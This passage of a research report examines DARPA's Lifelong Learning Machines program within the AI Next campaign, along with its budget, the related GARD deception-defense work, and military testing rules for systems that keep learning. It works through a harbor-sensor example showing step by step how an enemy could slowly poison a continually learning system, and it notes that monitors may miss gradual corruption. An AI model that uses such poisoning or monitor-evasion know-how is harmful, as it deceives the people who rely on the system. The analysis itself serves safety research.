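The largest increase went to an applied research project called Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis. Its budget was $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 and $96.9 million in fiscal 2019, and DARPA requested $161.2 million for fiscal 2020. Congress had added $25 million to the 2019 budget on its own initiative, without which the project would have received $71.9 million, only slightly more than the year before. DARPA's own expansion of the project came in the 2020 request, the first it prepared after announcing AI Next. The agency expected the project's budget to reach $188.9 million by 2024.

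### Was L2M part of the campaign?

DARPA does not seem to have published a full list of AI Next programs. Neither the announcement nor the campaign's web page names L2M. No archived version of that page listing L2M has been found, nor has an official agenda for the colloquium DARPA held on its AI research in March 2019. L2M also fits the campaign's reasoning better than its five areas. In the announcement, DARPA criticized second-wave systems because they "do not adapt to changing conditions", which is the problem L2M was meant to solve, but none of the five areas mentions learning during use.

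Press reports do not show whether DARPA counted L2M in AI Next. Defense One's *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative* named three existing programs as part of the campaign: Communicating with Computers, Explainable AI, and Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems. These were only examples, so L2M's absence is only weak evidence that DARPA left it out.

The closest thing to an official list is a slide Highnam presented on 3 October 2018, less than four weeks after the announcement. It includes "Biologically inspired lifelong learning machines" alongside Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and other work. Another slide in the talk describes AI Next as a recent accomplishment. However, the programs appear under the heading "AI investment strategy", which could refer to DARPA's AI research in general.

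Highnam's Senate testimony lists L2M first under "Current Programs", ahead of Explainable AI and Machine Common Sense, and covers AI Next afterwards under its own heading. The headings evidently separate individual programs from the overall plan, and do not show which programs belonged to it. Both of the other programs were linked to the campaign. Defense One had named Explainable AI as part of AI Next, and DARPA launched Machine Common Sense a month after the campaign's announcement, in pursuit of one of its stated aims.

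The colloquium is better evidence of a link between L2M and AI Next. DARPA said the event was meant to publicize its AI research, and opened the invitation with a description of AI Next. AFCEA's *Sneaking a Peek at DARPA's AI Colloquium* reported that 18 briefings were expected and that DARPA had about 80 AI-related programs. L2M's manager, Siegelmann, gave one of the talks, on ways around the barriers to continuous learning (Siegelmann, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Colloquium*). DARPA was therefore using L2M to publicize its AI work at an event tied to the campaign.

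Walker's definition is the strongest reason to count L2M as part of AI Next. If AI Next included all of DARPA's AI investments, it included L2M, a machine-learning program the agency was already funding. But L2M existed before the campaign absorbed it, so its results are not evidence of what AI Next started.

### Following L2M's money

The March 2019 request lists amounts for L2M and for three programs that DARPA began funding in fiscal 2019. One of these, Learning with Less Labels, aimed to reduce the number of labeled examples needed for training. Another, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), sought ways to defend AI systems against people trying to fool them.

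| Program, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2M | 19.0 | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| Machine Common Sense | none | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GARD | none | 6.1 | 17.2 |
| Learning with Less Labels | none | 6.3 | 14.5 |

L2M's $19.0 million in fiscal 2018 was about 5% of an average year's funding for AI Next, but nearly all of that fiscal year came before the campaign. It ended on 30 September, three weeks after Walker's speech. The $16.1 million for fiscal 2019, the campaign's first full year, was about 4%. L2M was an ordinary-sized DARPA program, and it did not grow when the agency expanded its AI research. By fiscal 2020 DARPA wanted slightly more money for Machine Common Sense and for GARD than for L2M.

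DARPA also moved L2M's funding. In fiscal 2018, L2M belonged to a project called Math and Computer Sciences, where it tied with one other program for the largest budget. DARPA then transferred it to Beyond Scaling Sciences, a project meant to keep electronics improving after manufacturers can no longer make the parts of silicon chips much smaller. L2M accounted for about a third of that project's funds. DARPA described L2M's aims the same way before and after the transfer, and the work it planned for 2019 and 2020 involved algorithms, biological mechanisms and tests, but no chip design.

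L2M's place in the organization is just as confusing. By the time of the colloquium, its manager had moved from the electronics office to I2O, but its funding had moved from a computing project to an electronics one. In *AI*, Scherlis (2020) listed more than a dozen of I2O's AI-related programs, including GARD and Machine Common Sense, but not L2M. In October 2021 L2M was back at DARPA's electronics summit, where Siegelmann had presented it in 2018. DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines Workshop* (2021) offered to help visitors use its results in working systems.

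The simplest explanation is that L2M officially remained an electronics program, even while an I2O manager ran it. That would fit with the account DARPA's spokesman gave in 2017, which placed L2M on the hardware side of the agency's AI work. It may also explain why L2M is so often missing from lists of DARPA's AI programs, since an office drawing up such a list would start with its own programs.

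### GARD and the problem of deception

L2M did influence the campaign. In the March 2019 request, DARPA describes GARD as "expanding on technical challenges encountered in the Lifelong Learning Machines program". It does not specify the challenges, but one was probably the risk of an enemy corrupting what a network learns. An enemy can corrupt an ordinary network's training only before engineers fix its weights. But a network still learning in the field is trained by whatever it encounters there, and an enemy can arrange some of those encounters. If a drone learned to recognize vehicles from what it saw on patrol, someone could park decoys along its route and gradually teach it to misidentify vehicles.

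The wording alone is not strong evidence, because DARPA uses similar wording for other new programs, and tying a new program to an old one is evidently a standard way to justify it. In the request, DARPA traces Learning with Less Labels to an issue in an earlier program on data analysis, and a program on safe electronic documents to one on adaptable software. But Siegelmann's talk at the colloquium the same month was called "Lifelong and Robust Machine Learning", so L2M's manager was treating the two problems together.

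GARD covered more than machines that learn in use. It aimed to measure how robust machine learning is in general, develop defenses and build a place to test them. These aims apply equally to a network with fixed weights, and they placed GARD in the campaign's adversarial AI area. The AI Next program that most clearly grew out of L2M was therefore one for protecting second-wave systems.

### After AI Next

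DARPA now marks AI Next as complete. Its successor, AI Forward, began with two workshops in the summer of 2023, attended by about 200 people from companies, universities and government. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* states that the agency had invested more than $2 billion through AI Next since 2018. This total is as hard to check as the original promise, because DARPA gives no breakdown there.

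AI Forward focused on trustworthy AI, which DARPA took to mean AI that works reliably and deals appropriately with people. The research had three parts: theory that sets limits on what a system can do, engineering methods for building systems that work outside the laboratory, and better cooperation between people and machines. Robust AI had included some of these topics in 2018, but DARPA now made trustworthiness the theme of the whole initiative. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for further AI Exploration awards.

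By then, DARPA reported that about 70% of its programs benefited from AI or machine learning, compared with the 32% (80 of 250) that Walker had called AI-related. "Benefited from" may be a looser test than "AI-related", but wording alone can't explain so large a rise. The number of programs working on AI itself grew more slowly, from over 20 to over 30.

DARPA's most visible current AI program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is in air combat. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 fighter under human supervision in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. An AI agent had already flown a one-of-a-kind experimental jet in a dogfight, but the F-16s come from the Air Force's ordinary fleet. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights at close range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and the next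 step is combat between aircraft too far apart for their pilots to see each other.

Other current work, such as CLARA, is closer to the original three-wave scheme. AI Forward's description referred to pushing "beyond second-wave machine learning techniques" without naming a third wave, but DARPA used the term "third wave" again in its December 2025 call for proposals.

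## Why did DARPA say the military needs AI that adapts, and does the case hold?

DARPA justified L2M, and third-wave research more generally, by arguing that soldiers will face situations nobody trained their machines for. That is a good reason to want AI that adapts, but a much weaker one to want AI that changes its own weights in the field, because there are usually safer ways to adapt, and a system that learns from whatever it encounters can also learn from what an enemy shows it.

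### The argument, step by step

DARPA officials made the case in pieces, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. Military situations are unpredictable, and data about them are scarce. On L2M's web page, DARPA calls the ability to react quickly and adapt "of primary importance" in defense. Highnam told the Senate that collecting, labeling and checking training data was "prohibitively costly and time-consuming".
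2. Training therefore can't prepare a system for everything. Siegelmann told Federal News Network around mid-2020 that AI which plays a computer game very well may fail if someone changes the brightness of the screen.
3. A system with fixed weights goes on failing until engineers retrain it. Siegelmann said users could not rely on training from half a year ago.
4. People can't make up for this, because events move too fast. In its request for applied computing research, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the agency argued that operations in new domains outpace "unaided humans".
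5. So machines must learn while they work. Highnam said this would let them "improve on the fly, recover from surprises" and stay in step with a changing world.

Siegelmann's own examples were mostly civilian: cars on ice, financial prediction and medical tests. When her interviewer asked about military applications and whether people could audit such systems' decisions, she described GARD, the program on deception, and did not name a military task.

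### Surprise, scarce data and speed

DARPA's budget request has better military examples. US forces may have to work at short notice in a place whose language few linguists know and no software translates. Radio is another example, because military planners traditionally assign each radio fixed frequencies, and an enemy can study the pattern and choose which frequencies to attack. Unlike a snowstorm that a car drives through, an enemy looks for whatever a fixed system handles badly, so the first two steps are more convincing for war than for most civilian uses.

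DARPA, though, addressed the language problem through a program called LORELEI, which did not rely on learning in the field. It used features common to all languages, along with data from related ones, to build translation tools quickly. LORELEI received $19.2 million in fiscal 2018, almost exactly as much as L2M. Scarce data are a reason to make better use of existing data, and a machine in the field may not get much more. A drone that sees a new type of vehicle twice has two pictures and nobody to label them. Siegelmann's car can learn on ice because a skid is immediate evidence of a mistake, but a drone that misidentifies a truck may never get such evidence.

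The third step is true only to a degree. In Fox News' *Pentagon approaches massive new AI, machine learning breakthrough*, Siegelmann herself said that a system "may fail" if something new is "different enough". How different it has to be depends on how broad the training was, and training has become far broader since then. Even in 2017, according to the text published by Technica Curiosa, Launchbury credited second-wave technology with a ship that could spend a couple of months without human directions on the open sea, which is hardly a controlled environment.

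Speed is an argument for automation, but automation doesn't have to involve learning. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, cites the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot as examples of defenses with autonomous modes. Such systems can respond to incoming missiles faster than a person could, without having to learn anything during the attack. Speed is even an argument against learning in the field, because if events move too fast for people to act, they also move too fast for people to check what a machine has just learned.

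### Other ways to adapt

The final step does not follow from the others unless every alternative fails. The table compares the main ones.

| Way of adapting | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broader training | Nothing after delivery | Some surprises will still be unlike anything in the data |
| Retraining between missions | The weights, which engineers can test before use | Data must get back to base, and the work takes time |
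| In-context learning | Information in the prompt | The lesson is lost with the prompt |
| Built-in adjustment | Settings, according to a fixed procedure | It covers only changes that designers foresaw |
| A human operator | Orders or plans | People may be too slow or out of contact |
| Learning in the field | The weights, during use | Forgetting, bad data and untested behavior |

DARPA was paying for several of these at the same time as L2M. EdgeCT, for example, aimed to keep military networks running by changing how computers exchanged data when the software detected a failure or an attack. DARPA's description of it does not mention machine learning.

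The problems behind Highnam's three benefits also need different remedies, because they arise over different lengths of time. A machine that meets a surprise has seconds to respond and perhaps one example to learn from, so it depends mostly on what it has already learned. Drift happens over weeks or months, which usually leaves time to retrain the system or correct its information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the 2026 war, after someone had labeled it a military facility, reportedly on the basis of outdated data. The remedy for an outdated label is to correct it, which a network that rewrites its own weights would not necessarily have done.

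Learning in the field makes most sense when a machine is out of contact for days or weeks. DARPA notes on its AI Next page that remote control proved vulnerable to electronic attack and suffers from delays over long distances. A drone whose communications are jammed can't ask an operator for help or download a new model.

An uncrewed ship that damages its rudder a thousand miles from port could relearn how to steer within an hour, because every turn would provide data on how the damaged rudder behaves. The enemy would have little control over what the ship learned, and engineers could limit how sharply it turns while it practices. L2M's approach has an advantage in this case. Learning which ships to attack would be much more dangerous, because the ship would rarely get feedback on whether its choices were right, and the enemy would have strong reason to mislead it.

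### Tay and poisoned data

Launchbury raised the main objection himself, in the same talk that made the three waves famous. Microsoft had put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter to converse with the public. People deliberately sent it offensive messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft took it down after 24 hours. Launchbury said Tay had been very successful at reflecting what it received. He concluded that engineers must be very careful about what data a continually learning system gets, because "skewed training data creates maladaptation".

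The users who corrupted Tay were doing it for fun. An enemy would have better reasons and more patience.

Suppose a harbor sensor estimates the normal speed of passing boats and raises an alarm at any boat more than 5 knots faster. The estimate starts at 10 knots. After each boat that causes no alarm, the software moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that boat's speed. An enemy sends a boat at 15 knots, which raises the estimate to 10.5. The next boat can go 15.5 knots without an alarm, and it raises the estimate to 11. After 40 such boats the estimate is 30 knots, and an attack boat can pass at 34 knots, a speed that would have set off a sensor with a fixed limit of 15 knots.

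To poison the estimate, the enemy has to supply most of the traffic. If an ordinary boat passed at 10 knots after every decoy, the estimate would never rise above 15 knots. Poisoning is therefore easiest where real data are scarce, and DARPA gave that scarcity as a reason for adaptive AI.

Launchbury used Tay to argue for the third wave. A system with an explanatory model of its situation might recognize that hundreds of similar insults from strangers are a prank, and avoid learning from them. But L2M did not require such a model, so his warning applies to L2M at least as much as to the systems it was supposed to improve on.

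### Testing a system that keeps changing

Even with honest data, a system that keeps learning after its test is no longer exactly the system that passed. DARPA acknowledged this in the 2019 budget request, in describing its Assured Autonomy program. It said that the best available methods of testing and verification applied only to "non-learning systems operating in well-characterized environments", and that autonomous systems that use machine learning therefore lacked rigorous assurance of safety.

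DARPA's examples went beyond systems that learn in the field and included neural networks for perception, which engineers may train once and then leave unchanged. Such networks are hard to test because nobody can try every possible input. Learning during use makes testing harder still, since the tester also has to consider every state the network might reach by learning. In a guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid changes to a system make it hard to generalize from particular tests, though it means changes that engineers make. L2M's evaluators avoided the difficulty by freezing each system's weights before every test.

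DARPA had two replies. First, it required L2M systems to be "subject to safety limits". In the harbor example, engineers could cap the estimate at 12 knots, so that the alarm would always sound for anything faster than 17 knots. Testers could check that limit once, however much the sensor learned afterward. But tighter limits, which make a system easier to trust, also leave it less room to learn. If a ferry company introduced a boat that did 25 knots, the sensor would raise an alarm every time it passed and could never adapt to it.

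DARPA's second reply was to assess safety continuously. Engineers often support a safety claim with an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim, and they traditionally complete it before delivery. Researchers in the Assured Autonomy program were to develop assurance cases that software could re-evaluate while the system ran, and monitors to detect when conditions differed from those in training. For example, if an aircraft's assurance case assumes clear weather and a monitor detects fog, part of the argument no longer holds, and the aircraft could slow down or hand control to a simpler program.

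This answer is sensible but incomplete. A monitor can detect that conditions have changed, but it is harder to detect that a system has learned the wrong lesson, especially if an enemy introduces the change slowly. DARPA seems to have taken the problem seriously, since it requested $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy for fiscal 2020, over 50% more than for L2M. Safety was also one of L2M's five core capabilities, but none of the program's five main measures tested it, so the published scores do not show whether the limits worked.

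### What the weapons directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles or cyber operations, so an unarmed surveillance drone could learn continuously without being subject to it. For weapons, it requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" they will work as expected, including against enemies who adapt. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, notes that the earlier version used the stronger word "ensure".

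Unless an exception applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The 2023 version added that a modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The department must also monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the department can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the review.

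The rule for modified weapons suits a weapon that engineers update in distinct versions. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had urged the department to define how the review would treat retrained models. The rule partly does this, but a weapon that learned a little every day might move outside its approval without producing a new version for officials to review. Officials could approve a range of behavior in advance, but they would again have to choose its limits.

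*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, deals with learning more directly. Test plans must explain when, how and how often a model trains, including whether it trains during the test, and what further testing each round of training requires. Testers must try to poison the data. They must also support monitoring after delivery and ways to restore an earlier version if a system starts to behave badly.

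The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, because the department considers its methods for testing such models the most mature. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as L2M's robotic leg did. Five years after DARPA described the gap in testing, the department still had no settled procedure for testing some of the systems L2M researchers had built.

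The rules may soon change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the deadline as 90 days, or early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Meanwhile, a Senate committee has proposed writing the existing review into law. Its bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work as expected. Weapons that keep learning would need more testing than others, but in the same year the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

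### Siegelmann's forecast

Siegelmann said that some L2M improvements were already going into real-world systems and that in five years AI systems would mainly be L2M systems or contain L2M components, according to an announcement from UMass Amherst, her university. TMCnet's *What is L2M* quotes her directly making nearly the same forecast. Neither page is dated, but both cover a DARPA medal that she also discussed in the Federal News Network interview, so the forecast dates from around 2020 and was due around 2025. The two pages share so much wording that they probably drew on the same material.

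The first half of the forecast was wrong. The most widely used AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are language models, whose weights normally stay fixed while people use them. The second half is too vague to judge. Developers do use replay when they retrain a model, but the technique is older than L2M, so its use does not show that a product contains anything from the program. Siegelmann's remark in the same announcement that it was "very hard for a machine to learn actively" has proved more accurate.

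### Adaptive AI in military use

Recent accounts of AI in war often call it adaptive without making clear what adapts. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years before the article. A swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers, and the drones' maker said that AI had identified the targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also writes that machine-learning systems can "adapt in real time". But a drone can respond to a new image, for example by turning left when its target does, without any change to its network's weights. Nothing in the account shows that these drones learned from the attack.

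NOTUS reported that language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT had helped US troops analyze data and identify likely targets in the war with Iran. In-context learning lets such models use a new intelligence report immediately, which gives commanders some of the flexibility DARPA wanted from L2M.

The 2024 testing manual suggests that the Pentagon generally expects to update its systems between uses. Testers assess a model "when intended learning is complete", and program managers must consider how to supply new data to update it as missions change. The manual also allows for learning during use, since testers are to look for unexpected behavior as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its input. These testing rules do not establish what every system in service does, and some classified or experimental systems may well learn in the field.

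It is also uncertain whether any of L2M's work reached a military user. Siegelmann did not name the real-world systems she had in mind, and DARPA's page for the completed program lists no military customer. A contractor could have reused a component in later work without mentioning L2M.
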